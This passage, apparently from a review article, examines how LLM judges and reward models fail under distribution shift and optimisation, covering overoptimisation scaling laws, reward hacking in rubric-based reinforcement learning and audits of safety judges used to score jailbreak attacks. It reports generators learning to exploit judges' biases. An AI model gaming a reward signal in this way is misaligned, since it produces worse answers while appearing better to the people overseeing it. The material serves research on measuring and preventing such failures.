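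However, a judge can't learn whose standards to apply from broad pretraining alone. HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful both contain ordinary English, so a model could process both equally well and still have no basis for predicting that the Anthropic Helpful labellers wanted something different. Pretraining may even make some errors more likely, if Clymer and colleagues are right that judges favour features common in pretraining text. A judge could then mark an essay with an unusual but excellent argument below a conventional one, even if nothing in the essays it was trained to grade favoured convention.

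Larger models may not solve this. Clymer and colleagues tested models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and found that transfer improved with size in the six broad categories but not, on average, on the stress tests. More of the larger models' mistakes also matched those of the low-perplexity rule. All of these models, and the judges that Singh and Le trained, are small or old by current standards.

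More recent reward models still have trouble when an instruction departs from what people usually prefer. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 state-of-the-art reward models on prompts written so that only one of several candidate responses is appropriate. The best model picked that response 49.27% of the time. This score is further from guesswork than it may look, because choosing among several candidates is harder than choosing between two. In Le's study, a student that was right on 76% of UltraFeedback pairs found the best of four responses only 54% of the time, even though it had trained on that dataset. The RMGAP result doesn't isolate the effect of a shift, since Zhou and Li evaluated finished models and did not control their training data. But it is consistent with the GENIES stress tests, in which reward models scored responses by what is generally desirable and gave too little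 weight to what the instruction asked for.

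## What happens when outputs are selected by the judge's score

Developers often use a judge to decide which responses people see or which ones a generator learns from. In best-of-n selection, a generator writes n responses to a prompt and software keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the generator so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Both methods favour responses that the judge overrates.

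### The best of a hundred

Suppose that score = quality + error, and that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves. Both average zero, so the judge is unbiased on ordinary responses. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and error has a standard deviation of σ. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and on average quality makes up a share 1/(1 + σ²) of any score. For the response with the highest score, this gives

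expected score = 2.51 × √(1 + σ²)

expected quality = 2.51 / √(1 + σ²)

| Standard deviation of error | Random pairs ranked correctly | Score of the best of 100 | Its expected quality | Its expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 60% | 7.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |

The score of the selected response rises as the judge gets worse, so a developer who compared two judges by these scores would choose the less accurate one.

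A judge with an error of 1 overrates half of all ordinary responses but about 99% of those selected by its score, so testing it on ordinary responses would show no bias. The same effect inflates success rates in safety tests that keep the attacks a judge scores as most harmful.

Errors of this size are realistic for reward models. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and all ten had an AUC below 0.74. Adding four measured features, such as length and toxicity, raised the best result to 0.84. These figures measure agreement with the annotators' choices, which are inconsistent, so the models' errors about quality may be smaller than the figures indicate.

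### How selection can lower quality

In this model, selecting from more candidates always helps a little. With an error of 3, expected quality rises from 0.8 for the best of 100 to 1.0 for the best of 1,000.

If the judge's error is independent of quality, selecting the highest-scoring response can't lower expected quality below the unselected average, whatever the distributions of error and quality. If one response improves while the errors of all 100 stay fixed, its score rises, so its chance of being selected can't fall. Good responses are therefore selected at least as often as bad ones.

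For quality to fall below the average, error must depend on quality. This happens when some property raises the score while making the response worse. Suppose a judge scores essays purely by length. Let z be an essay's length in standard deviations above the average, and suppose its true quality is

quality = z − (z² − 1)/2

Readers then prefer longer essays up to one standard deviation above the average length, and like them less and less beyond that point. The average quality is zero.

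| Number of candidates | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −1.57 |

Across ordinary essays, this judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.82, which would look good in a standard evaluation. Yet the essay it scores highest out of 100 is worse on average than one picked at random, because the judge extrapolates in a straight line past the point where the true relationship changes direction. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports the general point. It argues that performance after optimisation depends on a judge's accuracy among high-quality responses, and that measures of its overall error are less informative.

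### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring this effect with people is expensive, because each point on the curve needs many fresh judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels. They then selected responses by the proxy's score and checked them with the gold model. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the numbers are dated, but later studies have mostly kept this design.

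Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new generator and the original one. This is the average of log(P/Q) over the new generator's responses, where P is a response's new probability and Q its old one. For best-of-n selection,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.4 for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d = √KL, the following formulas fitted the average gold reward R, measured relative to the original generator:

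best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The positive constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both formulas, gold reward rises to a peak and then falls, eventually below its starting value. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate near that point.

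Because KL grows so slowly with n, best-of-n selection needs a very large n to reduce gold reward substantially. If gold reward peaked at the best of 100, the formula would not bring it back to its starting value until about the best of 5 million. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each step starts from the generator that the last step produced. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL for the same gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the curves looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

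Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and β fell smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one's.

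Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold reward to independent error like that in the best-of-100 example. They show that such error can't make gold reward fall if quality and error follow bell curves. They expect the fall comes mainly from responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where features such as length no longer indicate quality. This is an interpretation of the reward curves, since they didn't measure which features caused the fall.

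### What a gold model cannot test

A gold reward model is also a neural network trained on a limited set of human preferences, so its scores become less reliable too as selection moves responses away from that set. Gao and colleagues give an example of this problem, in which they asked what is full of holes but still holds water and selected answers with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| Candidates | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
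|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, described as swirling air full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model rightly rated the tornado below the sponge, but it gave the pothole the highest score of the three. If the gold model and the proxy share a mistake, selection can exploit it without lowering the gold curve, so the experiment could underestimate the damage people would see. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may have correlated errors, and that their setting leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. For example, labellers may reward answers that only look right, and users may approve of flattery, a suspected factor in the problems with OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

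A recent replication used larger models but kept a synthetic gold standard. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They also proved an upper limit on the gain in gold reward:

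gain ≤ σ_R × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of gold reward, K is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that rewards are normally distributed and independent across responses. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The generator can do no better than choose the best of those. Allowing K to grow faster than log(pM) adds no guaranteed benefit and risks overoptimisation.

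In the experiments, the highest gain for each proxy was close to linear in √log M, with a straight line explaining 97% to 99% of the variation when labels were noiseless. √log M grows by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the returns to extra data diminish quickly. The exact formula is less certain, because log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding new prompts, so their main experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones.

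### Rare, extreme errors and KL penalties

Developers who train a generator by reinforcement learning often subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the generator and its original version. They hope that a generator that stays close to its original behaviour will avoid responses that the judge scores inaccurately. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

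The penalty can fail completely if some errors are rare but enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when a generator's rewards are heavy-tailed, another generator can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

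Suppose that an ordinary response scores above x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A new generator could draw one response in 100 from those scoring above 1,000 and otherwise behave normally. Its average reward would rise by about 15, while its KL divergence from the original generator would be only 0.15, less than the divergence produced by selecting the better of two responses. If it drew one response in 100,000 from those scoring above a million, the average reward would rise by the same amount, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the extreme scores are errors, almost all responses are as good as before, but none is reliably better.

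Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove a similar result for selecting responses above a score threshold. If errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average quality of the selected responses returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. Heavy-tailed errors can push quality below that average only if error and quality are dependent.

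If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty lets expected quality grow without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. This can fail when errors depend on quality. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only responses of middling quality (between −1 and 1) have any error. Those responses come to dominate the highest scores, so stronger selection eventually stops improving quality. The paper gives the limiting quality as 0, but with the bell-curve error it specifies, the limit works out at 1.

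To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed on 16,000 chatbot responses and were harder to classify on random text. A search for text with unusually high scores found nothing extreme enough to exploit easily. They conclude that dependence between error and quality more likely explains the falls that Gao and colleagues observed. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the distribution of scores rather than errors, and OpenAI's reward models may have behaved differently. However, the same kind of fall occurs when scores have a fixed maximum, where heavy tails cannot be the cause.

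### Rubrics as the training signal

Developers often use such scores to train generators on medical advice and other tasks without checkable answers. Each prompt has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and an LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so it lies between 0 and 1.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. Reinforcement learning can teach a generator to exploit a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers, but not noise that changes every time the judge scores a response. Best-of-n selection will still favour responses that score well by chance.

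Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the results. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and wrongly credited 10.3% of them. The strong judge agreed on 92.1%.

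The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medical | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
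| Strong | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's agreement with the panel on the original model's responses did not predict that most of the medical credits it gave later would be wrong. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

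A better judge didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalised errors and other undesirable content.

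If the panel's verdicts without the rubric are right, training made the responses worse, just as length made the essays worse in the essay example. HealthBench gives a more favourable result for the same run, but it also uses rubrics, so it may miss the same faults. No human experts compared the responses, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with newer generators of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade responses to separate test questions. For the largest generator, the stronger judge's score on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 before declining, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the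 stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

A constant difference in strictness between the two judges could not make one score fall while the other rose. But the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the responses changed, so this test also needs human grades to confirm it.

These curves resemble those of Gao and colleagues, but they don't show that one formula fits every case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against fitting a universal law across studies that use different tasks, judges and measures. For example, a training step can represent different amounts of optimisation in different studies, and a point on a rubric doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of gold reward.

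### Ensembles and other remedies during training

One remedy is to average the scores of several judges (an ensemble). In the best-of-100 example, averaging nine judges with independent errors of 3 reduces the error to 1 and raises the expected quality of the selected response from 0.8 to 1.8. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, nine judges raise the expected quality only to 1.0, and no number of judges can raise it above about 1.1. Averaging makes no difference if all the judges score essays by length.

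The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites two 2023 studies as evidence that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation without removing it. In their literature review, Oprea and Bâra similarly conclude that ensembles leave blind spots that optimisation can exploit.

LLM judges from different developers may also share errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the cases where their two judges wrongly gave credit into three types: accepting part of a compound criterion, treating unstated content as stated, and accepting a loose match. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same for both judges. The judges may have made their mistakes on different responses, so this is only suggestive evidence of correlated errors.

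An ensemble can also be used for more than averaging scores. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes using the spread between LLM judges' scores as part of the reward during training. Penalising disagreement should discourage responses that only some judges overrate, but it can't discourage those they all overrate.

Yang and colleagues tried changing the rubric instead. At each training step they removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so the generator could not rely on any single criterion for its reward. This raised the largest generator's average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% on science, and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The science score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change. Peak scores barely changed, so a developer who could identify the peak and stop training there would gain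 little from the method.

Finding the peak normally requires a more reliable judge than the one used for training. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a signal that doesn't need one. The generator writes responses while shown the rubric, and the signal measures how likely the generator is to produce those same responses without seeing it. This signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four main runs. It may be less useful when the rubric is flawed, since it measures how well the generator has learned the rubric.

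Fresh labels address the shift more directly, because they cover the kinds of response that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing a training run into k equal parts and training a new reward model before each part. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in the parts add up to d, the final gold reward increases by β × d × log k. They did not test this prediction. They expect the formula to fail once the parts become too short, because it implies an impossible, unlimited gain as k grows.

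## Audits of LLM judges against human experts

Many of the experiments on selection checked a judge's scores against a stronger model. An audit instead compares the judge's verdicts with those of people, ideally experts in the subject. Medicine has produced many such comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which LLMs assessed text such as clinical notes, diagnoses and advice to patients. In the 13 studies whose raw agreement rates it compares, the judge agreed with the experts in 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%.

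Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If two raters both call most texts acceptable, they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the raters gave each verdict at the same rates but independently of each other. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one of the reviewed studies, raw agreement of 0.80 corresponded to a κ of 0.59, which implies a p_e of about 0.51. The median κ across ten studies was 0.78.

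These averages suggest that LLM judges often come close to expert opinion, but audits that focus on difficult or unusual cases have found much larger errors.

### Near-chance verdicts on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines LLM judges that decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. Safety researchers use these judges to measure how often attacks make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. An attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge flags at least one response as harmful.

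The researchers tested four open chatbots on 100 harmful requests, using five methods of attack that ranged from plain requests to automated rewriting and sampling thousands of variants. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired annotators for the rest. They checked 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful.

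The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than a coin flip. The paper reports it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Accuracy also depended on which chatbot and attack produced the response. In a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to plain requests ranged from 45% for those from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for those from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

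JailJudge's AUC on Llama-3.1-8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where guessing would give 0.5. AUC depends only on how a judge ranks the responses, so a badly placed cut-off between harmless and harmful doesn't explain these results.

These figures measure accuracy only on responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful before people labelled them. The researchers filtered responses this way because most attacks fail, and they would otherwise have spent most of their budget on obvious refusals. If a judge recognised all of 9,000 refusals and was right about 55% of 1,000 flagged responses, its accuracy over all 10,000 would be 95.5%, even though it was barely better than guessing on the flagged ones.

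Of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged, people rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so it was right about only 22% of them. The paper swaps the percentages for these two counts, but it also reports fewer responses at each higher rating from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.

The filtering makes it hard to determine how much of the error comes from distribution shift. The researchers contrast their results with the high agreement in earlier validation studies, but those studies did not select their test cases in this way. Responses to plain requests, which involve no adversarial rewriting, were among the hardest to judge for Llama-3.1-8B, so distorted text from attacks can't be the whole explanation. The differences between chatbots are better evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on the generator. Singh and colleagues found that training a judge on outdated generators lowered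 its accuracy on newer ones by only about 4 points on maths, which also suggests that the choice of difficult cases contributed substantially to the near-chance results here.

Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The annotators counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge that counts only responses with usable instructions as harmful would label those responses differently, even if it interpreted them correctly.

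### Corrected success rates

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. The researchers used it to correct the success rates of attacks:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

If only 22% of the responses that a judge flags as harmful are actually harmful, a reported attack success rate of 90% falls to about 20% after correction. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. This attack uses a form of best-of-n selection, sampling many variants of a request and picking the response that a judge scores as most harmful. It can therefore appear to succeed only because the judge wrongly flags harmless responses.

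The correction is rough, partly because it leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed. A later section explains a fuller correction, which uses the judge's rates of both false alarms and misses. The number of flagged responses per request also matters. If each flagged response had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, at least one of five would be harmful 71% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses before counting a request as a success. But a judge may wrongly flag every response to a certain request, in which case five flags are little better evidence than one.

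The researchers also tracked responses as several attacks progressed. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly level, and the judges did not become more accurate. StrongREJECT's filtering probably reduced the share of refusals in the sample, so the sample is weak evidence of whether longer attacks made chatbots refuse less often.

### Judges that are wrong together

A developer who doubts one judge might use several and trust their verdict when they agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this with a judge concordance score. If p is the share of judges that call a response harmful, the score is

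S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where a term with p = 0 or p = 1 counts as zero. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. The score needs no human labels, but it is the same whether the judges are all right or all wrong.

For several of the 100 requests, average concordance among the judges was close to 1, yet they consistently contradicted the human labels. Averaging the judges' scores also did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings. Concordance can still help find responses that the judges disagree on, which people should then check.

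The researchers also tested whether the same responses were difficult for every judge. For each judge, they measured accuracy on the responses that the other three had all got wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% overall to 30% on these responses, and another's fell from 54% to 17%. When exactly one of the other three was right, the fourth judge was right 34% to 45% of the time.

A shared tendency to flag too much, or too little, could produce overlap figures much like those in the audit, even if the judges share no detailed misunderstandings. Suppose four judges each flag 80% of all responses at random. On a balanced set, each is right half the time. A response that three of them get wrong is almost always harmless, and the fourth judge also flags 80% of harmless responses, so its accuracy on these cases is about 21%. A majority vote would not correct the errors under either explanation.

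The healthcare review by Li and colleagues describes a more specific cause of shared errors. A judge and a generator from the same model family were probably trained on similar data and have similar gaps in their knowledge, so the judge may miss errors that it would also have made. Using judges from different developers may reduce this risk. In one of the reviewed studies, a panel of GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek agreed with experts on 90% of items about lung cancer care. The panel also had a detailed rubric, which may account for some of the agreement.

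Another way to improve accuracy is to test only on cases that judges handle well. The coin-flip researchers kept the 41 requests on which the judges had been most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that increase is probably luck, since they used the same data to select the requests and to measure the improvement. An attack's success on requests that are easy to judge may also be a poor guide to its success on subtler ones.

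### Style taken for substance

The machine-written GRE essays showed that clean grammar can mislead a scoring model built on measured features. An LLM judge can also read the argument, but it may still give too much weight to how a text sounds. The clearest example comes from Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. Candidates for the chamber must write a judgment on a set of facts. To pass, they need at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

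In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three LLMs write judgments for the 2025 exam under its time limit. The official examining committee marked the judgments. The researchers then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

The table gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

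| Criterion and maximum mark | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Style and language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

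All three judgments would have failed. Among other errors, the committee found citations of provisions that did not exist and a judgment dated earlier than the appeal it decided. GPT-4o gave every judgment 28 of the 30 marks for legal provisions, while the committee gave each of them zero. For style and language, GPT-4o marked two of the three judgments only one point higher than the committee did.

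Karp and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o concentrated on surface features. This is plausible, because the committee members also thought the texts looked valid until they read them closely. Fluent legal prose normally comes from people who know the law, so fluency could easily be a proxy feature for sound reasoning. But the marks alone don't establish that GPT-4o relied on fluency. It gave generous marks on almost every criterion, which could also reflect a general tendency to avoid low marks.

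GPT-4o's totals were about 63 points too high on average, but uniformly stricter marking would not have made them accurate. Subtracting 63 from each total would leave all three judgments between 22 and 27, whereas the committee's marks ranged from 8 to 37. GPT-4o's narrower range resembles the reversion to an average answer described earlier, but three texts marked by one model, which is now old, are too little evidence to identify the cause. GPT-4o also marked no judgments by human candidates, so the experiment can't show whether it would have marked ordinary legal writing more accurately.

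The healthcare review describes the same pattern in several of its studies. LLM judges gave high scores to fluent text that contained factual errors, and treated clear organisation as a sign of completeness and an assertive tone as a sign of expertise. In one study of clinical summaries, their scores sometimes correlated less well with experts' scores than those from BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity between texts.

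In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators about whether medical concepts were valid (κ = 0.78), but κ fell to 0.24 for deliberately altered concepts. The judge was the same in both tests, so the alterations probably caused the drop. Part of the difference could also come from a different mix of valid and invalid concepts, because κ depends on how common each verdict is.

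An LLM judge's verdict can change with the style of a response even when the substance stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which an apology at the start of a response shifted safety judges' preferences by up to 98%. A chatbot that apologises before complying with a harmful request could therefore appear safer than one that complies directly.

### Judges that keep their own definition of harm

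Organisations disagree about what a chatbot should be allowed to discuss. A newspaper may need descriptions of violence that a school would block. Developers therefore usually write a policy into the judge's prompt and assume the judge will follow it.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with ten general LLMs and three models fine-tuned for safety as judges. The main test set contained 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, which professional annotators had labelled by category and severity. These labels let the researchers calculate the correct verdict under any policy without collecting new ones.

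They describe a judge's verdict as the result of two steps:

verdict = g(h(x), s)

In the first step, h, the judge determines what a prompt x contains and how severe that content is. In the second step, g, it applies the policy s to decide whether such content is safe. The researchers define the judge's steerability as the share of its verdicts that change when one policy replaces another.

Under one new policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive subject counted as unsafe, including a neutral question about where to find help. On average, the judges changed 5% of their verdicts, although the new policies required changes to more than 15%. So they made at most about a third of the necessary changes, and fewer if some of their changes were wrong or random.

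The judges were about as accurate without any policy as they were with the original one. An ordinary test of agreement with people would therefore not have shown a developer that the judge made little use of the written rules.

This is concept shift, because the prompts stayed the same and only the rule changed. The experiment therefore ties the errors directly to a shift, which the coin-flip audit did not. Misunderstanding of the policies does not fully explain the judges' difficulty, because steerability more than doubled when the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked whether each prompt belonged to class 1 or class 2 under the same definitions.

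Alloula and colleagues explain this in terms of prior belief. Suppose training has led a judge to assign a 99% probability that a request is unsafe, and a new policy counts as four-to-one evidence that it is safe. The odds that the request is unsafe fall from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1, which is still a probability of 96%. If the judge had started at 60%, the same evidence would have lowered the probability to 27% and changed the verdict. The researchers did not measure these probabilities directly, but the result with neutral class labels fits the explanation.

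Another test used an absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it perfectly, but the Claude models and a small multilingual model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of the dangerous prompts wrong, labelling them unsafe when the policy counted them as safe. Some developers may want this behaviour, since a judge that accepts any definition of harm is easier to manipulate. It is a problem mainly for an organisation that assumes the judge is following its policy.

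The judges used new facts better than new rules. A second test set contained 194 English prompts with slang or references to events from after July 2024, near the end of the judges' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unsafe prompts they catch, by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. The judges changed their verdicts more often when a prompt contained words that are rare in large collections of web text. This also fits the idea that new information has more effect when the prior belief is weak.

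### Policies that change and policies that only look different

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found much larger changes in verdicts. They tested judges on records of what AI agents had done, first with a strict policy and then with a lenient one that covered the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost always from unsafe to safe, which is the correct direction under a more lenient policy.

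The choice of cases may account for much of the difference. Strict and lenient human labels differed on half of the main sample but on only about 10% of the benchmark, and a policy should have the greatest effect on these borderline cases. Weng and colleagues' policies also kept the usual idea of harm and changed only the threshold, whereas one of Alloula and colleagues' policies declared a dangerous subject safe. This can't be the full explanation, because Alloula and colleagues' other policy only made the threshold stricter and the judges still adapted poorly.

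A trustworthy judge should also give the same verdict when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Weng and colleagues tested this with rewritten policies that three annotators had confirmed were equivalent to the originals. They also ran each judge repeatedly on an identical prompt to measure how often its verdicts changed without any rewording, and subtracted that rate from their results. After this correction, rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. For three of the four judges, the rewrite that changed the most verdicts moved an exception from the middle of the policy to a section at the beginning.

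The figures don't strongly support the abstract's claim that the judges respond to real changes and cosmetic rewrites with comparable strength. The smallest effect of a lenient policy (32%) is more than three times the largest excess effect of rewording. But a few percentage points can matter when a developer compares two agents with close safety scores.

The four main judges were inexpensive models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Its verdicts changed no more often after equivalent rewrites than between repeated runs of the same prompt. About 31% of its changes were still on clear cases with equivalent policies, but ordinary variation between runs might explain them. Sensitivity to wording may therefore be less of a problem for the strongest judges. The result doesn't show whether they would follow a policy that conflicts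 with their training.

### Skill that varies from task to task

An LLM judge that does well on one task may do badly on another that looks similar. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 LLMs with human raters on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items. (JudgeBench is a separate benchmark that tests judges' preferences between pairs of answers.) Where possible, the models received the same instructions as the human raters.

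The table shows results for two of the models. It uses κ for categorical verdicts and ρ, the rank correlation with human ratings, for graded ratings. The human upper bound is the agreement between one person's ratings and the combined ratings of several people.

| What the judge assessed | Measure | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x22B | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, ordinary cases | κ | 0.84 | 0.72 | Not estimated |
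| Instruction following, adversarial cases | κ | 0.58 | 0.20 | Not estimated |
| Factual consistency of summaries | κ | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | κ | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0.27 |
| Quality of recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Plausibility of replies in phone conversations | ρ | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| English–German translation (2020) | ρ | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Quality of chatbot dialogue (Persona Chat) | ρ | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

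GPT-4o came close to the human upper bound on summaries and exceeded it on recipes. It was far below the bound on chatbot dialogue, so the difficulty of the task for people doesn't fully explain the judge's poor results. The six models with the most complete results all agreed with people less often than chance would predict (negative κ) when judging the safety of conversations. Some models refused to judge sensitive material, and the researchers replaced missing verdicts with random ones. Random verdicts would pull κ towards zero but would not make it clearly negative.

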